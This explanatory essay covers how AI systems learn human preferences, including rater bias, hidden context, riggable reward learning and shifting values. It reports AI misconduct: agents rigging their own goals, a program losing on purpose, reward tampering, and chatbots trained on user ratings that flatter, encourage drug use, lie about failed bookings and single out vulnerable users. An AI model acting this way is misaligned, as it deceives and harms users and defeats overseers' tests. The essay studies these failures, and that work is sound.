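The same test can fail to detect a fixed bias. Someone who notices every bad meal but sometimes mistakes a good one for a bad one will react to the run of bad meals just as an unbiased person would. In the main version of the test, the observer also has to make the person keep returning while the meals are bad. Biechy and colleagues describe another version that leaves the person free to choose. Their proof covers idealised people who learn by a particular algorithm. Whether an observer could detect confirmation bias just by watching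 is still an open question.

Chatbot developers can use a less intrusive method, which multiplies the difference in reward in the Bradley-Terry formula by a number β that describes how reliably a rater's choices follow that difference. Developers usually apply one β to all comparisons, but *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) has a language model estimate how likely each comparison is to be biased, and sets β accordingly. When one option's reward is higher by 1, lowering β from 1 to 0.2 reduces the predicted chance that a rater chooses it from 73% to 55%. It also gives the comparison less influence on the reward model. Adjusting β this way improved the learned rewards even when the language model detected bias imperfectly. However, it weakens a biased answer's influence without reversing it, so a bias that affects nearly all the answers would remain. The paper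 also warns of paternalism, since a machine would be overruling what people explicitly said.

### Hidden context

When people disagree, the method for combining their answers determines whose wishes prevail. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term *hidden context* for anything that affects people's answers but is missing from the reward model's data, such as the rater's identity, mood or instructions.

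Suppose that 55% of households rank tea first, cocoa second and coffee third, and the other 45% rank cocoa first, coffee second and tea third. A majority prefers tea to cocoa, and the same majority prefers it to coffee. But an engineer who pools all the comparisons, without recording who made them, gets the following proportions:

| Drink | Preferred to tea | Preferred to cocoa | Preferred to coffee | Total |
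|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tea | – | 0.55 | 0.55 | 1.10 |
| Cocoa | 0.45 | – | 1.00 | 1.45 |
| Coffee | 0.45 | 0.00 | – | 0.45 |

These totals are a version of the *Borda count*, a voting rule in which an option's score is the number of other options it beats, added up across all ballots. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that a Bradley-Terry reward model fitted to pooled comparisons ranks the options by Borda count if every pair comes up equally often. The robot will therefore make cocoa.

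Cocoa is a defensible compromise, because nobody ranks it last. But the engineers never decided to use this voting rule, and it has some odd properties. Without coffee on the menu, tea would win by 55 to 45, so including coffee changes the winner from tea to cocoa even though nobody ranks coffee first. People can also gain by lying. If the tea drinkers claimed to like cocoa least, the totals would be 1.10 for tea, 0.90 for cocoa and 1.00 for coffee, and tea would win.

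The rule also ignores how much people care. In an example from the paper, a chatbot advises students on applying to college, and most of its users come from well-off families. Reading about a grant for poorer students annoys them, but the poorer students need to know about it. Suppose the information is worth −1 point to each of the 80% who are well off and 20 points to each of the others. On average it is worth (0.8 × −1) + (0.2 × 20) = 3.2 points, but 80% of the comparisons favor leaving it out, so the chatbot learns to do that.

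More comparisons would not correct this. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that when some of the context is hidden, even unlimited comparisons cannot always reveal which option has the higher average value. But if the hidden influences vary in the same way for every option, as random errors might, the reward model will usually rank the options correctly.

Their remedy, *distributional preference learning*, gives each answer a range of possible scores instead of a single one. In one version, answer a has an average score μ(a) and a spread σ(a), and

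P(a over b) = Φ( [μ(a) − μ(b)] / √[σ(a)² + σ(b)²] ),

where Φ converts its input to a probability by means of the bell curve. A wide spread indicates that something outside the data affects how people judge the answer. The method also estimates r², the share of all the variation in scores that the answers themselves account for.

The method was tested on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, without telling the reward model which of the two a rater was judging. With the first version of the method, r² was 0.89 for the helpfulness data and 0.77 for the harmlessness data, but only 0.53 for the two combined. The lower r² for the combined data showed that something was missing, without anyone having labelled it.

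The spread of scores can also be used to make a chatbot more cautious. A *jailbreak* is a prompt designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer. The harmful answer might have an average score of 2 and a spread of 2, because raters who judged helpfulness liked it and the others did not. A refusal might have an average of 1 and a spread of 0.5. An ordinary reward model ranks the harmful answer higher. If each answer is instead ranked by the score it has only a 1% chance of falling below, the harmful answer gets about −2.7 and the refusal about −0.2, so the refusal ranks higher.

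| Reward model, trained on the combined data | Prefers the harmful answer | Accuracy on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Average and spread, cautious | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Separate probability for each possible score, cautious | 13.4% | 66.2% |

Without the caution, both new models preferred the harmful answer more often (30.5% and 32.1%) than the standard model did, so the improvement came from the caution. Caution is the right response to a jailbreak, but it would not help the poorer students. Opinions about the grant information also vary widely, so a cautious chatbot might avoid it. A wide spread could come from two groups with different needs, two readings of the instructions, or raters with no settled view. Each of these calls for a different response, but the spread does not show which one caused it.

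### Are preferences the right target?

A deeper problem is that some raters have no settled view. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues hold that people construct their preferences as the occasion requires. If so, a machine that satisfies preferences is aimed at a by-product rather than at what produces it. They add that the standard theory of rational choice requires preferences to be consistent but allows cruel ones. They propose instead to align each AI system with standards that suit its role, such as those of a good assistant, and to have the people affected agree on them.

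At the end of a bad day, the tea robot's owner might say that she never wants to see another guest. A robot that satisfied her expressed preferences would cancel Saturday's dinner, but a good assistant would wait and ask her again in the morning.

Ghafouri and colleagues accept that people often construct their preferences but think these constructed preferences can still be useful. If somebody chooses A over B in 75% of settings, she has a weak preference for A, and it can be reasonable to train on it. They would discard only answers that reflect no preference, and correct for features, such as wording, that the machine should not learn. They describe some preferences as genuine because they stay the same when the question is reworded, last over time and predict what people do.

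Standards for a role also have this problem, because they have to come from people's judgements. Ghafouri and colleagues found that ratings of harm changed a lot when they removed inconsistent raters, and any standard for a good assistant would have to include judgements of harm. Such a standard also leaves much undecided. For example, a good assistant brings people the drinks they like, but it still has to find out whether a particular person likes tea.

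Zhi-Xuan and colleagues are most persuasive when they argue that a learner should look for the reasons behind an answer. If the owner's preferences come from her reasons, a robot that knows she likes company but needs quiet after work can predict that she will welcome "company" on a Sunday and refuse an "interruption" on a Monday. Her answers alone would make her look inconsistent.

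## Feedback that the learner can change

If the tea robot knows that its owner welcomes "company" but refuses an "interruption", it can use this to interpret her answers, but also to influence which answer she gives through its choice of words. A learner that acts on people can gather evidence it could not get by watching them, but its actions can also change what it is trying to measure. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) applies this to constructed preferences. If people form their preferences while interacting with a system, the system helps to produce the signals that it then tries to maximise.

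### Three paths from action to rating

Normally the robot's action has a result, and the owner rates the result:

action → result → rating.

The action can also reach the rating by other paths:

| Path | Example | Her rating once she knows what the robot did |
|---|---|---|
| action → rating | It asks for her rating while guests are listening, and she is too polite to complain | Lower, because she never meant it |
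| action → beliefs → rating | It has run out of her favourite tea and tells her that a cheap substitute is the real thing | Lower, because it deceived her |
| action → values → rating | It adds a little more sugar each week until she no longer enjoys tea without it | Perhaps the same, because she now likes sweet tea |

Asking people again with hindsight, as the experimenters did with the chatbot's shoppers, can reveal the second kind of influence. It may not reveal the third, because the robot has already changed the person who is looking back.

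Designers cannot forbid all influence on beliefs and values, because a teacher changes what people believe, and a friend who takes someone to her first opera may change what she loves. Looking for manipulative tactics is not enough either. *The Hidden Puppet Master* (2026) analysed 1,035 conversations between people and AI systems and found that existing methods for detecting these tactics did not track how much people's beliefs changed. Language models predicted the change moderately well, with correlations of about 0.3 to 0.5.

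### Choosing whom to ask

*Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) describes a child who asks one parent which career to pursue and adopts whatever goal the parent names. Banking is the easier career, so the child will earn 10 points if its goal is to be a banker and only 1 if its goal is to be a doctor. The child knows that its mother will say "banker" and its father "doctor", so it asks its mother and learns nothing from her answer.

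The child will even pay to do this. Suppose that asking the mother costs 1 point, whatever the goal:

| | Score as a banker | Score as a doctor | Score under the goal it ends up with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask the mother | 9 | 0 | 9 |
| Ask the father | 10 | 1 | 1 |

Asking the father scores 1 point higher under either goal, but the child still asks the mother because the question changes the goal that determines the child's score.

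A learning process is *unriggable* if the learner's actions cannot change, on average, which reward function it ends up with. Let h be a complete history of actions and observations, and let π be the learner's policy. Then

Σ P(h | π) E[R | h]

must be the same for every π, where the sum runs over all histories and E[R | h] is the average of the reward functions that the process might assign after h. The same must hold from any point partway through. Everitt and Hutter's constraint on their chess program had a similar purpose.

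An *uninfluenceable* process meets a stricter condition. Some fact about the environment μ determines the reward function, or at least its probability, and the history only provides evidence about that fact:

P(R | h) = Σ P(R | μ) P(μ | h).

The child's question can be of either kind, or neither, depending on the parents:

| The parents' answers | Chance of "banker" from the mother | Chance of "banker" from the father | Type of learning |
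|---|---|---|---|
| They always agree, and either answer is equally likely | 50% | 50% | Uninfluenceable |
| Each answer is a separate coin toss | 50% | 50% | Unriggable but influenceable |
| The mother says "banker", the father "doctor" | 100% | 0% | Riggable |

With separate coin tosses, the child cannot make "banker" more likely. But whenever the parents would disagree, the child's choice of parent determines its goal, so the goal is not settled by any fact from before that choice.

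Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable. Not every unriggable process is uninfluenceable, but Armstrong and colleagues proved that each one has an uninfluenceable counterpart that leads to the same behaviour, provided the set of possible environments is large enough. The counterpart may contain strange goals, which makes this result less reassuring. In the coin-toss case, the counterpart's reward for a child whose parents would both say "banker" is 1.5 times the banker's score minus 0.5 times the doctor's.

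A chess example shows how a learner can exploit an unriggable process. A coin toss decides whether a program plays white or black, and normally the program gets a point if its own side wins. Before the toss, it can reverse the rule so that it gets the point if its opponent wins. Either way, it has a 50% chance of getting the goal "white wins", so the process is unriggable. The program still reverses the rule, because losing on purpose is much easier than winning.

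In a small grid simulation of the child's problem, money was worth 10 to a banker, a stethoscope was worth 1 to a doctor, and each step subtracted 0.1. Until the agent asked a parent, its reward was the average of the banker's and the doctor's. When both parents were certain to say "doctor", the agent went straight for the money without asking. This scored 4.9 by the average but −0.1 by the doctor's standard, under which it could have earned 0.9. When the agent knew that its mother would say "banker", it still walked over to ask her, because only an actual answer could settle its goal, and it earned 9.5 instead of 9.9. When each parent was equally likely to give either answer, the agent asked the father because he was nearer, for an expected reward of 5.2. If the mother's answer was the correct one, however, its true expected reward was 2.45, and asking her would have raised it to 5.0.

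One proposed remedy is to define the goal by what would have happened without the learner's interference. Suppose somebody tells an agent to maximise the reward that a person will write in an envelope within the hour. The agent can tamper with the envelope by writing in its own reward. If the instruction refers instead to what the person would have written if nobody had switched the agent on, tampering gains the agent nothing.

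For the tea robot, this would mean serving the wishes its owner would have had without a robot. That protects her from the gradual increase in sugar but ignores anything she has come to enjoy thanks to the robot. The designers would have to define terms like "asking" and "parent" precisely and in advance. Armstrong and colleagues expect almost any process that people can modify while it runs to be riggable.

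### If values come before feedback

In the child's case, the answer creates the goal. Most work on value learning instead assumes that a person already has values and that her answers reflect them. In *(C)IRL is not solely a learning process*, Armstrong (2016) argued that even assistance games would lead to manipulation, because a robot that maximises whatever values it learns has a motive to learn ones that are easy to satisfy. Paul Christiano disagreed in the comments, arguing that the robot cannot gain by changing the feedback if its model treats values as fixed before its first action and feedback as their effect. Such a robot would give less weight to an answer it knew it had caused, and it would have no reason to cause one if it didn't know it was doing so.

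Another commenter, jessicata, gave an example in which a machine assigns a 40% probability to a woman liking heroin. The drug would be worth 5 to her if she likes it and −5 if she doesn't, so giving it to her has an expected value of (0.4 × 5) − (0.6 × 5) = −1. The machine also assigns an 80% probability to her reporting her taste correctly, whether or not it gives her the drug. It would learn just as much without giving her the drug, so it leaves her alone.

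The result changes if the machine uses one model to predict what she will say and another to interpret it. Suppose the first correctly predicts that anyone who gets heroin will ask for more, while the second still treats her words as 80% reliable. The machine then expects her to ask for more, and expects to conclude that she likes heroin with probability

(0.4 × 0.8) / (0.4 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.2) ≈ 0.73.

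The machine therefore calculates that the drug is worth (0.73 × 5) − (0.27 × 5) = 2.3 and gives it to her. A machine with a single accurate model would predict that she would ask for more whatever her values were. Her request would then be no evidence about her values, so the probability would stay at 40% and the drug would still be worth −1.

jessicata and Christiano objected that nobody had proposed using two inconsistent models. Armstrong said that his own version differed from jessicata's reconstruction, but it also separated prediction from interpretation. In it, the interpreting model could treat people as perfectly rational. If somebody points a gun at a man and orders him to say he is happy, such a model infers that he enjoys being threatened. This is a serious mistake, but it is a mistake about people. Christiano's point stands that the remedy is a better model of how values lead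 to words.

His reply holds when the person's values exist before the machine acts, when the machine uses the same model to predict and interpret her, and when its behaviour comes from planning with that model. A wish for tea tonight meets the first condition, but a woman's view of how her grandchildren should live with intelligent machines may not, because she may form it over years of conversation, some of it with the machines.

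Chatbots trained directly on ratings fail the last condition. Their training doesn't represent a value separately from the rating, which might measure it wrongly, so it reinforces whatever raises the rating. The later versions of o3 that sided with their grader suggest that training can also produce a system that pursues approval as a goal, whatever its designers' theory.

A robot with a wrong model can also do harm without any motive to manipulate. If its model leaves out the effect of its sugar on the owner's taste, the robot has no reason to try to change her taste, but it may change it anyway and record the new taste as something it has discovered about her. Christiano himself doubted that anyone could build a good enough model of how people's words and actions depend on their preferences.

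### Which version of the person should judge?

When values do change, designers have to decide whose judgement counts: the person's before the change, after it, or some combination. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, study this choice with a model they call a *dynamic reward Markov decision process*:

⟨S, Θ, A, T, {R_θ}⟩.

The symbols mean much the same as in an assistance game, except that θ now covers the person's whole state of mind, including beliefs and emotions, and the machine's actions can change θ. R_θ is the person's reward function in state θ.

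In one example, Bob doesn't want to see conspiracy theories, and the first one he sees is worth −100 to him. But it turns him into a believer, who values each further one at 100. A machine that adds up his reactions over three steps gets −100 + 100 + 100 = 100, so it scores higher by converting him than by leaving him alone. In another example, adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it makes him unhappy. His AI assistant could motivate him to become one, but he would then hate it.

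Carroll and colleagues compared eight objectives that a designer might choose:

| Objective | Whose judgement counts | What goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person's at each moment | It rewards converting Bob |
| Final reward | The person's at the end | It rewards converting Bob even in a single step |
| Initial reward | The person's at the start | It makes Derek a poet and keeps him one; if Bob starts as a believer, it keeps him one too |
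| Natural shifts | Those the person would have had without the machine | It gives up on helping people improve their values beyond that, and can still push Derek into poetry |
| Constrained real-time reward | The person's at each moment, but the machine may not alter how her mind develops | It rules out teaching and therapy that change her mind, and often allows only inaction |
| Myopic reward | The person's now, ignoring the future | It can still reward clickbait, and makes the machine less capable |
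| Privileged reward | One state of mind that the designers consider correct | Somebody has to choose it, and pursuing it can still change the person's mind for the worse |
| ParetoUD | Every state of mind the person could reach | It may allow only inaction, as it does for Bob |

Two of these resemble common practice. Recommender systems that maximise clicks over time optimise something like real-time reward. Ordinary RLHF is closer to final reward, because people judge an answer after reading it, when it may already have flattered or misled them.

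*ParetoUD*, the paper's own proposal, allows a policy only if every reachable version of the person considers it at least as good as doing nothing. Among the allowed policies, it selects one for which no alternative would be better for one version without being worse for another. This permits help that every version welcomes but rules out help that any version would regret, which may exclude much of what a good therapist does.

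Changing how far ahead the machine plans doesn't solve the problem either. With a short horizon, it has less time to influence people and gain reward from doing so. But it also misses later harms, such as the loss of a user's trust after they click on clickbait. YouTube explored longer horizons partly for that reason. Carroll and colleagues also proved that if a single irreversible change would raise a person's long-run average reward, a machine that maximises real-time reward will make that change once its horizon is long enough.

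These toy examples assume that the designers know exactly how the person's mind would change. Real designers would know much less, so their choice would be harder. The mathematics also leaves out the most important distinction, between good and bad influence. If Bob at first hated concerts and came to love them, the numbers could be exactly the same, but many people would call the influence a kindness. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) similarly distinguishes legitimate from illegitimate changes of preference, and concludes that a developer has to understand what caused a change before deciding whether to follow it.

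In this model, the reward functions cannot directly express a person's wishes about how she changes, though the model could be extended to include them. Many people have such wishes. The robot's owner might be glad if it talked her into walking more and furious if it talked her out of seeing her friends. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) cites a related proposal by Kanwal and Tran that alignment should regulate how AI systems influence the development of human preferences, rather than aim at people's current preferences.

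### Manipulation learned from user feedback

Most experiments on training with user feedback replace the users with language models, which is cheaper and avoids harming anyone. *PRISM-X* (2026) compared these simulated users with real ones and found that the simulated users were much more sycophantic, meaning they agreed and flattered too readily. In real conversations, the user's and the chatbot's flattery reinforced each other, but in simulated ones the chatbot flattered less when the user flattered more. The size of an effect in simulation is therefore a poor guide to its size with real users.

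Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2026), in *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL*, trained 11 language models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. Half of the simulated users were "gameable", meaning they rewarded answers that pleased them at the time but would harm them later. One asked whether to take up smoking to stay thin for a modelling career, and a trained model encouraged her to. The experimenters measured how much more harmfully each model treated gameable users than others. This difference tended to be smaller in larger models when the model acted as a life coach and its instructions described the user's character (a correlation of −0.84 with size). It tended to be larger in larger models when the model was a general assistant and had to infer the user's character from her writing (+0.81 for personal advice and +0.72 for political questions). Most standard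 safety tests did not predict which models would exploit gameable users. All 11 models are far smaller than the leading chatbots, so these trends may not hold at larger sizes.

*CharacterFlywheel* (2026) reports this problem in real user ratings of a public chatbot. Users tended to press the thumbs-up button at the end of a conversation, amid thanks and good wishes, so a reward model trained on these ratings would encourage flattery. Users also seldom gave a thumbs-up to a clarifying question, even when it led to a good answer, so training on the ratings would discourage questions that a value learner needs to ask. The developers did not train directly on the ratings and used them only as additional scores for ranking answers.

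A study in *Science* in March 2026 tested how flattery from language models affects people. The Decoder's *AI sycophancy makes people less likely to apologize* reports that 11 models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than humans did. In experiments with 2,405 people, a single conversation with a flattering model reduced their willingness to apologise or repair a relationship by up to 28%, yet they preferred the flattering models. WTOP's *AI is giving bad advice to flatter its users* (2026) adds that making the tone more neutral without changing the content made no difference. The study did not train any models on the participants' reactions, but it shows that such training would reward flattery.

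El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, trained two models on the choices of simulated customers, voters and social media users. They used two training methods and checked for five kinds of harmful content, which became more common after training in 18 of the 20 comparisons. Most rates stayed low. One model's sales pitches beat those of its untrained version in 55.9% of contests, while the share that misrepresented the product rose from 2.28% to 2.60%. The largest increase was in social media posts, where disinformation rose from 1.66% to 4.79% for one model, although it fell for the other. Real people also preferred the trained model's sales pitches, in 520 of 925 comparisons.

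Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) provide the most detailed evidence in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They repeatedly trained a safety-trained model, which had behaved well in almost all of their tests, on simulated thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Within a few rounds, it encouraged drug use and violence in users who wanted encouragement. When a booking tool failed, it told users that their tickets were booked, and this false belief changed the ratings they gave.

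Even when only 2% of users were vulnerable, the model learned to recognise them from descriptions of their character and misbehaved only with them. The usual tests for sycophancy and toxicity showed no difference between this model and the original. Williams and colleagues also tried training over conversations of up to ten turns, which would leave more room for gradual influence, but the training was too unstable to show whether the longer conversations made the behaviour worse.

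The countermeasures worked only partly. Mixing in safety data, even as 75% of the training material, improved the model's scores on standard tests but did little to reduce the harmful behaviour. Using another language model to remove harmful conversations from the training data helped in some settings. It stopped the booking assistant from lying about tickets, but the assistant then learned to talk users out of their trips, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather.
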